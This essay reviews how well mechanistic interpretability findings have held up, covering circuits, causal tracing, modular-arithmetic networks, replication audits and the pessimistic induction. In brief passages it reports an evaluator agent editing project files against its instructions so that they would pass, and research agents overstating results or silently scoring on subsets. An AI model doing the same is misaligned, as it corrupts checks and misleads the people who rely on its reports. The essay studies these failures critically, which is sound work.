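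Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences designed to damage particular heads. In one set, they replaced the correct answer with a random name, such as "Stephanie", to disrupt name copying. After three passes, the model scored "Mary" at 21.7 and "Elizabeth", which did not appear in the sentence, at 21.4. As the researchers had expected, the name movers could no longer copy the right name. When they retrained the damaged model on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned. These results support the heads' claimed jobs better than another search on the same model would, because the researchers used those jobs to predict where the damage would appear. However, a third set of corrupted sentences made no noticeable difference to the circuit.

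### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely makes a mistake on the IOI task, so a circuit can score well on average without accounting for any of the mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 100,000 IOI sentences, and it chose the wrong name in 884 of them. Wang and colleagues' circuit chose the same name as the model for 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit scored 96% on the paper's usual measure, average faithfulness.

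Circuits found by automated methods did little better, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though some of these methods aimed to match all of the model's output, including its errors. The figures also depend on how researchers neutralise the rest of the model. When they used activations from individual sentences instead of averages, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. The gap persisted when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, so the missed errors were not just near-ties that any small disturbance would flip.

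Next they searched for what the circuit had left out. They added back 63 attention head outputs, each at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

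The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack", which restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. Part of the effect ran through the S-inhibition heads, which the original circuit included without some of their input.

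The IOI claim now stands in a narrower form. The 26 heads exist, most of them do roughly what Wang and colleagues described, and together they explain how GPT-2 small succeeds on a family of similar sentences. They don't explain most of its failures, which is a serious gap for an inspector who wants to know why a model went wrong.

### Where a fact is, and where to change it

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a similar kind of patching to investigate where GPT models store facts. They gave the models statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the activations for "Space Needle" so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations one layer and one token at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject brought the answer back most strongly, and the layers of neurons there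 were responsible for much of the effect. Meng and colleagues called the method causal tracing and concluded that these middle layers store facts about the subject.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to find layers where a model appeared to store a fact, then rewrote the weights of one such layer. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded. This seemed to confirm the tracing result, since the edit changed the fact in the place where tracing had found it.

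Hase and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing gives the strongest signal. They measured the tracing signal for many facts, edited each fact at different layers, and found almost no relation between the signal and the edit's success. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer alone could predict how well an edit would work, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction. They also tried several versions of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. Only one showed a clear relation, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

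It remains true that restoring the middle layers brings the answer back and that editing them changes it. But Hase and colleagues overturned the inference from one result to the other. One plausible reason the inference fails is that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can control the answer, but not that the model normally stores the fact there.

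### Addition on a clock face

Nobody knows in advance how a language model performs a task, so some researchers study small networks that learn a mathematical task, where they can check every possible input. A common choice is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on 30% of all pairs of such numbers. It first memorised these examples and only much later learned to add pairs it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues claimed to have worked out the whole method that it learned:

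1. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and stores the cosine and sine of the angle. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. It combines the values for a and b into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), which amounts to turning by one angle and then by the other.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.
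4. It does this for five different values of w and adds the results. The five waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

They had four kinds of evidence. The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Formulas built from waves at a single frequency fitted most neurons well. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The method also gives a formula for the network's output, a weighted sum of the five cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the network's own scores with this formula reduced the error.

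Other teams found the same pattern. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies from 2022 to 2025 in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a small set of waves in recurrent networks, which have a different design.

Whether every network combines the two numbers in the same way was another matter. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported two methods, which they named after a clock and a pizza. In the clock method, which is Nanda and colleagues' account, the network's attention layer turns two points on the circle into a third point at the angle w(a + b). This requires multiplying values together. In the pizza method, the attention layer simply adds the two points:

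(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The right-hand side still depends on a + b, but its length depends on the distance between a and b, and shrinks almost to zero when the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with fixed, uniform attention used the pizza method, and they used this dependence on distance to distinguish it from the method Nanda and colleagues had described. That method now appeared to be one of several solutions.

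Later researchers revised this criticism too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clock and pizza networks both carry out the same, more general algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They studied all the neurons that used the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in the input to each group lay in a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. The neurons' activity in both networks also depended on the distance between a and b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza network.

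Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method could work in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. They support this with a proof that rests on assumptions about how neurons are tuned, and with measurements of many trained networks. In one design, where the network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the neurons' inputs formed a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. The researchers treat the disc as a flattened version of this torus.

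In Nanda and colleagues' claim, the circle, the small set of frequencies and the formula for the output have held up. The later work mostly replaces their account of how the network gets from two separate angles to the sum.

### Three accounts of combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a collection of actions in which doing one after another always gives another action in the collection. The six ways to rearrange three cards in a row also form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six. A network can learn to predict the result of combining two rearrangements.

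*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock idea to all such groups. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2×2 table of numbers, or matrix, describes it. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement. Representation theory is the branch of mathematics that describes groups with matrices in this way. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the product.

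Their main network worked with the 120 rearrangements of five cards. Two patterns that the theory predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its output scores, and the researchers could recover the product matrices from its activations almost exactly. When they removed the part of the activations corresponding to the main product, the error rose from nearly zero to above the level expected from guessing. They found signs of the same method in networks trained on seven different groups, although separately trained networks used different matrices.

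Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons rule out answers. With three cards, one neuron might deal with the question of whether the left card ends up on the right. It adds two numbers:

- The first number depends on where the first rearrangement moves the left card. It is 1 for the left, 0 for the middle and −1 for the right.
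- The second number depends on which card position the second rearrangement moves to the right. It is −1 for the left, 0 for the middle and 1 for the right.

The two numbers add up to zero when the second rearrangement picks up the card from where the first one put it, and in that case the left card ends up on the right. If the total isn't zero, the left card ends up somewhere else. A neuron passes on only positive totals, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative ones. With enough neurons testing different questions of this kind, only one answer remains possible. The rearrangements that send a given card to a given place form a coset, which gives the account its name.

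More than 99% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks showed some concentration on cosets, and for most of them it was almost perfect. The researchers predicted that reversing the sign of one of the two inputs would destroy the cancellation, while reversing both would preserve it. Across 128 networks, accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. They also predicted that letting neurons pass on negative totals as positive ones would make each a cleaner switch, and the error fell in the same networks. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well, and they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case of even and odd numbers of swaps.

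Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each account had captured part of the structure. For example, suppose a neuron's value depends only on where one corner of the triangle ends up, measured along a single line. The matrices determine that value, as Chughtai and colleagues' account requires. The value is also the same for every rearrangement that sends the corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues' account requires. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to an input has this form exactly when it has both properties.

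Chughtai and colleagues had also not worked out how the neurons would multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network learned numbers that cancel only in the right cases. The combined account also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results often learned one set of 4×4 matrices for five cards and seldom another of the same size. The first set needs at least 25 neurons, and the second needs at least 100.

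To check their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee is weak. For 45 of 100 networks trained on five cards, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new account also gave 0% for roughly half of the networks, and when the researchers looked inside many of these, they found that the networks did not fit it. A weak guarantee is poor evidence against an explanation, though, because an unnecessarily crude calculation can also produce one.

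Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not be using cosets in the way described, and the results again fit the coset account. The interventions could have refuted that account, but Stander and colleagues' results did little to confirm it.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for a system of continuous review, since two peer-reviewed papers had reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. They say inconsistent methods made the papers hard to compare, but that is only part of the explanation. All three teams used the same task and network design, and the first two had looked for different properties of the same neurons, neither of which ruled out the other.

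### What the surviving claims share

The claims that survived are narrow. Wang and colleagues' list of heads holds for similar sentences in one small model. In their preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the names. Nanda and colleagues' formula describes the output of networks trained on one kind of addition. Most revisions were to broader statements that accompanied these results, such as the three-step procedure for IOI or the claim that networks multiply matrices.

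The number of experiments supporting a claim matters less than whether any of them can distinguish it from a rival explanation. The evidence for the name movers comes from patching, the heads' weights and training designed to damage them, and it is hard to think of another function that would fit all three. Chughtai and colleagues had four lines of evidence, but Stander and colleagues could account for most of it with cosets.

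Exact predictions were the most demanding tests. The IOI circuit looked nearly complete when judged by average faithfulness, but Zhang and colleagues found gaps when they asked which wrong name the model would choose. Wu and colleagues' proofs separated the networks they understood from those they did not, which earlier interventions had not done. But predictions this exact are easiest to make for small networks. Stander and colleagues point out that they could run their networks on every possible input and analyse them with a well-developed branch of mathematics, but researchers who study language models can do neither.

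## How often do published findings hold up?

Many well-known interpretability claims have needed revision, but it doesn't follow that most claims would. To measure a failure rate, researchers need a list of claims drawn up before anyone knows which are weak, a serious retest of each one, and a rule for what counts as failure. Psychologists tried this in the 2010s, when the Reproducibility Project: Psychology set out to repeat 100 key findings from leading journals, according to the editorial *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026). Nobody appears to have done the same for interpretability. Existing studies measure other things, such as how strongly papers word their claims and whether their code runs.

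### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues applied their three levels of causal evidence (from lowest to highest, association, intervention and counterfactual) to 186 claims from 50 papers. They rated each claim twice, once for what its method can establish and once for what its wording asserts. A probe can establish an association, and activation patching can establish the effect of an intervention. The word "predicts" is at the association level, "mediates" is at the intervention level, and "encodes", "computes" and "THE circuit" are at the counterfactual level. A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method.

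Joshi and colleagues found a gap between claim and evidence in 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score. Most of these claims were one level too strong, typically because researchers had called a patching result "the circuit". Of all the scored claims, 12.4% were two levels too strong, as when researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something. In twelve cases the gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", and not counting those as gaps lowered the rate to 47.0%. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

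| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating knowledge in a model | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied work | 7 | 35% |

Circuit papers probably do worst because they describe what each part does, and verbs such as "performs" and "moves" count as the highest level. Applied papers mostly report how well a tool worked.

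Claude Opus 4.5 coded the claims first, with human oversight, and then seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, coded them separately from identical instructions. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, just below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set as their target. All seven models agreed on only about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap was 34.4% in DeepSeek V3's coding, 65.6% in Mistral Large's, and 41.9% in Opus 4.5's second coding. Joshi and colleagues call the range of 47% to 54% robust, but it covers only the choice about conventional wording, not these larger differences between annotators.

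The levels are also debatable. The annotators' instructions put "encodes" at the highest level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a researcher who reports a probe result in those words has not overstated it.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that findings are untrustworthy. They coded "may encode" the same as "encodes" because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader could take away from a paper. One of their anonymous examples is a paper that described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. The wording was too strong for the method, but several other groups had replicated the findings.

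They also searched citations, code repositories, forum posts and authors' retrospectives for each claim, and recorded whether anyone had tried to replicate it and whether the attempt succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. This comes closer to a failure rate than anything else in the study, but they don't report the totals. Their analysis script includes tables of replication results, but they left that part switched off.

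### Assumptions that papers leave out

A carefully worded claim can still rely on a condition that nobody has checked. Suppose a researcher patches a component and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the component normally carries the answer, she has to assume that patching didn't activate a pathway that is usually idle. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions and expect authors to state them.

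Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the papers on the IOI circuit and on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. None had a section on its assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't discuss them. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what had to be true for the claim to follow, and three more did this with caveats. The other two, which kept the measure separate from the assumptions, were critiques of existing methods.

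Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, and again found no section on assumptions. This adds less than it appears to, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, which can't contain such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions, scoring 0.26 on an agreement scale similar to the one above. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a performance measure in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

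The audit of ten papers is more informative because Lin and Liu searched the full text, but they chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them. It shows only that authors left assumptions unstated, and those assumptions may still be true. Lin and Liu's strongest example of concern is SAEs, whose features Leask and colleagues later found to be neither a complete set nor indivisible. But the original SAE papers had not claimed completeness, so readers were partly responsible for that assumption.

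### Running the code again

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half trying to replicate known results such as the IOI circuit and half studying open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten, including the code for editing facts in GPT models.

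MechEvalAgent compared each project's plan, code and conclusions. It then tried to reproduce the results without seeing the final report, and tested whether the finding held for a new model or new data. A human expert also worked through the same checklist for each project, taking 2.2 hours on average. The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts missed.

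Some of the problems were serious. In one project, an AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported a proposed circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, an agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert didn't notice. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full data. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

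More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Most of the failures were errors in running the code, such as a missing package or arrays of mismatched sizes, and the research agents often fixed them a few steps later. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of findings that are wrong. MechEvalAgent also checked every project three times, and a project failed a checklist item if it failed in any of the three runs. On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9% of the items, and the AI projects about 75%.

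The 51 extra problems need some discounting too. MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when the experts didn't, and they agreed on this item in only 30% to 40% of projects. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them looked at each project. They also found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, a research agent presented the score from a single translation task as if it described the full set of tasks.

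Bai and colleagues found that reading a report is a poor way to check it. When they gave the evaluator only the final report, or the code without permission to run it, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited a project's files, against its instructions, so that the project would pass.

### Sixteen claims for AI systems to test

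Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true replication study in *Mechanist*. They took 16 recent papers on topics such as safety, reasoning and the interpretation of features, and gave the main claim of each to three AI systems. They withheld the papers and their code, so the systems had to design their own experiments. Human experts scored each attempt on its design, execution, analysis and use of data. Mechanist, the system Wang, Fang and colleagues built, scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four criteria. This was about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research.

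These percentages measure how well the systems did the work. An attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it explained the difference plausibly. The three systems made 48 attempts on 16 claims, but the researchers don't report how many of the claims held up.

A count would also have been hard to interpret. The systems had the expected results in advance, and they may have been trained on the papers. Bai and colleagues warn that AI agents can rely on remembered conclusions when they repeat published work. An attempt can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. In one steering experiment, Claude Code replaced the required method and used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist chose the strength by testing it on separate data. Choices like these were enough to change the result in the dispute over steering with SAEs.

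### People who repeat other people's experiments

Some researchers want people to be paid to replicate papers. *zroe1's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, reports trouble replicating several well-received safety papers. It describes one as "mostly false" and says its good statistics depended on a very specific test. The post estimates that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. Several readers offered money. Others were more cautious, and one who had worked on a similar project said it took far longer than 25 hours.

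The post names none of the papers. When asked, zroe1 replied that it would be unfair to name one without a detailed explanation, which would take about ten more hours. Readers therefore can't check the accusation, which concerns AI safety research in general, not just interpretability. One commenter noted that some papers are basically right but hard to reproduce because they leave out small details, and a replicator could mistake them for papers that are wrong.

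Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. The fellows often repeated experiments on newer models than the original papers had used. Some results held, including Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning, which gave a similar result with GPT-5.5. Other experiments were hard to repeat because the code was incomplete, used different settings from the paper or had never been public. The group planned to rerun a selection of experiments whenever a company releases a new model, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper. Its results will be useful for judging particular papers but won't give a replication rate for interpretability, because the group picks influential papers and much of its work concerns how models behave rather than what happens inside them.

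A related problem, raised by Lan and colleagues, is that replications often leave no public trace. Researchers discuss failed reproductions, small extensions and doubts about a method in chat servers, social media threads and private emails, where other people can't find them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone could attach such results to a published claim, even long after peer review. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if an experiment failed, readers could see which claims were in doubt.

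Lan and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually turn the most useful criticisms into shared guidelines. Biologists and doctors already have such standards, including the minimum details that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They don't want the guidelines treated as the final test of a study, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They also concede that the platform would be of little use unless many people took part.

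The proposal would make successful replications visible, which matters because researchers can seldom publish them as papers. But volunteers would still choose which claims to test, so the platform would not produce a representative sample.

### Ten claims and several failure rates

Even with a complete record, two careful readers could count it differently. The table lists ten claims that later researchers retested.

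| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT has a model of the board | Confirmed |
| That model is non-linear | Contradicted |
| One direction governs refusal in chat models | Narrowed |
| SAE features can steer a model | Narrowed |
| 26 attention heads carry out the IOI task in GPT-2 small | Narrowed |
| GPT-2 small solves that task in three steps | Narrowed |
| Tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it | Contradicted |
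| Networks that learn clock addition place the numbers on a circle | Confirmed |
| These networks multiply points on the circle to add them | Contradicted |
| Networks that learn to combine shuffles multiply matrices | Narrowed |

The failure rate is 3 out of 10 (30%) if only contradicted claims count as failures, and 8 out of 10 (80%) if every claim that had to change counts. Both rates are valid, since the first measures how often a claim turns out to be wrong and the second how often it does not survive as published.

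The labels are debatable. The claim about matrices is labeled "narrowed" because a later account kept part of it, but a stricter reader could side with Stander and colleagues and call it "contradicted", which would raise the lower rate to 40%.

The revision rate also depends on what counts as one claim. The ten claims come from seven lines of research, each of which had at least one claim revised, so the rate by line of research is 100%. Almost none of the claims would count as revised if revision meant only that the original measurements were wrong, because later researchers mostly disputed what the measurements meant.

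Other fields have this problem too, and they have far better data on it. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated studies from across the social and behavioural sciences and judged whether each replication had succeeded using thirteen methods. The success rate was 28.6% by one method and 74.8% by another. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They expected some decline because they had repeated only positive results, which tend to include lucky ones. Interpretability papers that report a striking feature or a neat circuit have probably been selected in a similar way.

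### Which claims researchers retest

The ten claims in the table are all ones that somebody thought worth retesting. Suppose they belong to a group of 100 claims, and nobody has retested the other 90. The share of the group that needs revision could be anywhere from 8%, if all 90 would survive a retest, to 98%, if none would. In general, if researchers have retested a share r of the claims and revised a share f of those, the rate for the whole group lies between r × f and r × f + (1 − r). Here r is 0.1 and f is 0.8. More retests of famous claims would do little to narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from claims that nobody has retested.

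This is hard to correct for because famous claims could be more or less reliable than the rest. A claim often becomes famous because it is bold, which gives later researchers more to revise, but famous papers may also have had more careful authors and better code. Access also affects which findings get retested. Most of the retested circuits are in GPT-2 small or tiny networks, which anyone can download or train, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet's activations are private.

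Publication also distorts the record in both directions. A researcher who overturns a well-known claim can publish a paper, while one who confirms it may have only a forum post, so published findings look less reliable than they are. But many failures are never published. Researchers who can't get a method to work may simply move on, and junior researchers, who do much of the replication, may hesitate to criticise established ones. The unnamed papers mentioned on LessWrong are failures of this kind, if the post is right about them. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

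### Similar to which past claims?

Anyone who applies a failure rate to a new finding has to choose a reference class, the group of past claims to compare it with. This choice can change the rate as much as the definition of failure can.

Grouping papers by method gives conflicting results. Joshi and colleagues found that circuit papers had the strongest wording relative to their evidence. By Lin and Liu's stricter count, all six SAE papers in the larger audit used a performance measure in place of an assumption, as did all three papers on causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model. Only two of the seven papers on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think researchers who use patching have become more careful because others published warnings about it. If so, a method's past record may be a poor guide to current work that uses it.

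Revision rates are hard to compare across model sizes because explanations of small networks face harder tests. A high rate for small networks may reflect the tests more than the claims, and claims about large models could look more reliable only because nobody has been able to check them as thoroughly.

The strength of a claim's wording seems to be a more promising predictor of whether it holds up. In the table above, both confirmed claims are about what a network represents, and all four claims about how a network carries out its task had to change. This fits circuit research, where narrow claims held up and broad ones didn't. But the ten claims are only one possible selection, and two confirmed claims are too few to establish a pattern.

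A narrow reference class resembles the new claim more closely but contains fewer cases. For example, Joshi and colleagues' figure for papers on locating knowledge comes from three papers. Of the ten claims in the table, only the one about steering concerns SAE features, and it is also the only one about a large commercial model.

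## How should a poor record change belief in a new finding?

A reader who has chosen a reference class and found that most of the claims in it needed revision still has to decide what to think of the next one. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether the failures of past theories give us reason to doubt present ones, which is a larger version of the same problem.

### The case for expecting failure

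Scientific realists hold that our successful theories are at least roughly true, and that the unseen things in them, such as electrons, exist. Their best-known argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, checked this against history. He counted a theory as successful if it explained many things and made predictions that came true. He listed a dozen theories that met this standard although their central objects don't exist. Doctors explained illness by the balance of bodily fluids, chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose objects we still believe in, he could find "half a dozen" whose objects we don't.

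In one of his subtler cases, geologists between about 1920 and 1960 explained much about the structure of the earth's crust while denying that continents move sideways. They described real features but got the mechanism wrong.

Laudan disputed the inference from a theory's success to its truth. Others go further and argue that because so many successful theories turned out to be false, scientists will eventually abandon the current ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* presents this argument as the standard form of the "pessimistic induction".

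The argument is awkward for interpretability because Laudan's marks of success, predictions that come true and interventions that work, are also what researchers use to support claims about features and circuits. The clock account of modular addition had both kinds of support, and later researchers still replaced its middle step. Meng and colleagues' edits to a model's facts worked, but they were poor evidence of where the model stores those facts.

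Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the case with five examples from the field's history. The first is feature visualisation, introduced in 2015 to find out what activates a single neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to features such as whiskers, but many respond to several unrelated things, and the pictures are often too strange to read unless someone has picked out the good ones. The second is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. They looked convincing but barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they probably didn't show what the network had learned. The third is the BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset. In the fourth, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter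 language model, that carry out one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The fifth is SAEs, which lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should plan on the assumption that this kind of research won't work out. They also argue that this is likely to continue, because a large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do it too. An explanation short enough to follow therefore has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The IOI circuit is consistent with this argument, since it reproduced the model's right answers but missed most of its errors. But the argument applies to explanations of a whole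 model or a complicated behaviour, and a claim that one direction tracks one property is small enough to be correct without leaving out cases.

The five examples also bear on different questions. The saliency maps, the BERT neuron and the Chinchilla result concern whether a claim was true or how widely it applied. The months of labour on Chinchilla and the SAEs' loss to a baseline concern whether the research is worth the effort, since a true finding can still be useless. Hendrycks and Hiscott's statement that no finding has stood the test of time is too strong, because the board representation in Othello-GPT and the circle in modular addition have both held up. They prefer representation engineering, an approach they have used themselves, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. But such patterns are features too, and claims about them have also needed revision,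 such as the claim that refusal has a single direction.

### Why the record doesn't settle the next case

Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that Laudan's list can't show that success is a poor sign of truth, because true theories may simply have been rare. Saatsi (2005) quotes his reasoning at length in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*. In an invented example, 10 of 100 past theories are true, and 9 of the true ones and 18 of the 90 false ones succeed. Successful false theories outnumber successful true ones two to one, but success is still a useful sign because it raises the chance that a theory is true from 10% to 33%.

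Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that realists and pessimists about science both neglect base rates. Their example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of illness, not 95%. The realist who infers truth from success overlooks that true theories may be as rare as the disease. The pessimist who projects past failures forward assumes that true theories are as rare now as they used to be. Magnus and Callender think nobody can find out the share of true theories, past or present, without first settling the dispute some other way. They recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms.

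Retail arguments can also use base rates when scientists can measure them. Physicists looking for the W particle had independent, well-tested theories that predicted how often other collisions would produce similar signals. Interpretability researchers can sometimes estimate such a rate, for example by counting how many "features" a method finds in an untrained network.

Saatsi isn't persuaded by Lewis's objection, which depends on a large pool of theories that were both false and unsuccessful. Saatsi sees no sensible way to decide what belongs in that pool, which could include only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything published in a journal. Interpretability has the same problem, because nobody knows how many circuits researchers sketched and then dropped.

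A reader of interpretability papers can avoid most of this dispute, including whether success is a sign of truth in general, because she only needs to know how often published claims like this one hold up. She can estimate this from a fair sample of similar claims, whether the false ones were published because the experiments were weak or because true claims are scarce. But she does need a good reason to think that the new claim is like the ones in the sample.

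Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that past failures are a poor guide if we know of a relevant difference between our predecessors and ourselves, and she thinks our better methods are such a difference. She borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a man who jumps off a 60-storey building and says "So far, so good" as he passes the 40th floor. His induction fails because of what else he knows about falling. Roush puts the burden on the pessimist to show that the new methods don't help, but she adds that the methods must have changed in the right way between a current theory and the one it replaced. A 2026 SAE paper that names its features from the examples that activate them most strongly still relies on the procedure that misled people about BERT, even if other methods have improved since.

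Lipton reaches a similar conclusion by asking what past errors indicate. In *Tracking Track Records* (Lipton, 2000), he defends the use of track records in general, since we rightly judge witnesses and thermometers by their past accuracy. A witness who has often said false things is probably dishonest or incompetent, and will go on being so. Lipton thinks false theories are different, because scientists propose a theory, refute it and propose another that contradicts it, so even a series that ends in the truth includes earlier falsehoods. If Kepler was right that planets move in ellipses, earlier astronomers would still have proposed the same wrong orbits.

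Both patterns occur in interpretability. Li and colleagues' claim that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly was a step towards the later claim that the representation is linear. The experiment that overturned the first claim is the main evidence for the second, so it would be a mistake to count the first claim's failure against the second. Labelling by top examples, on the other hand, is a lasting fault that will keep producing bad labels until researchers stop relying on it.

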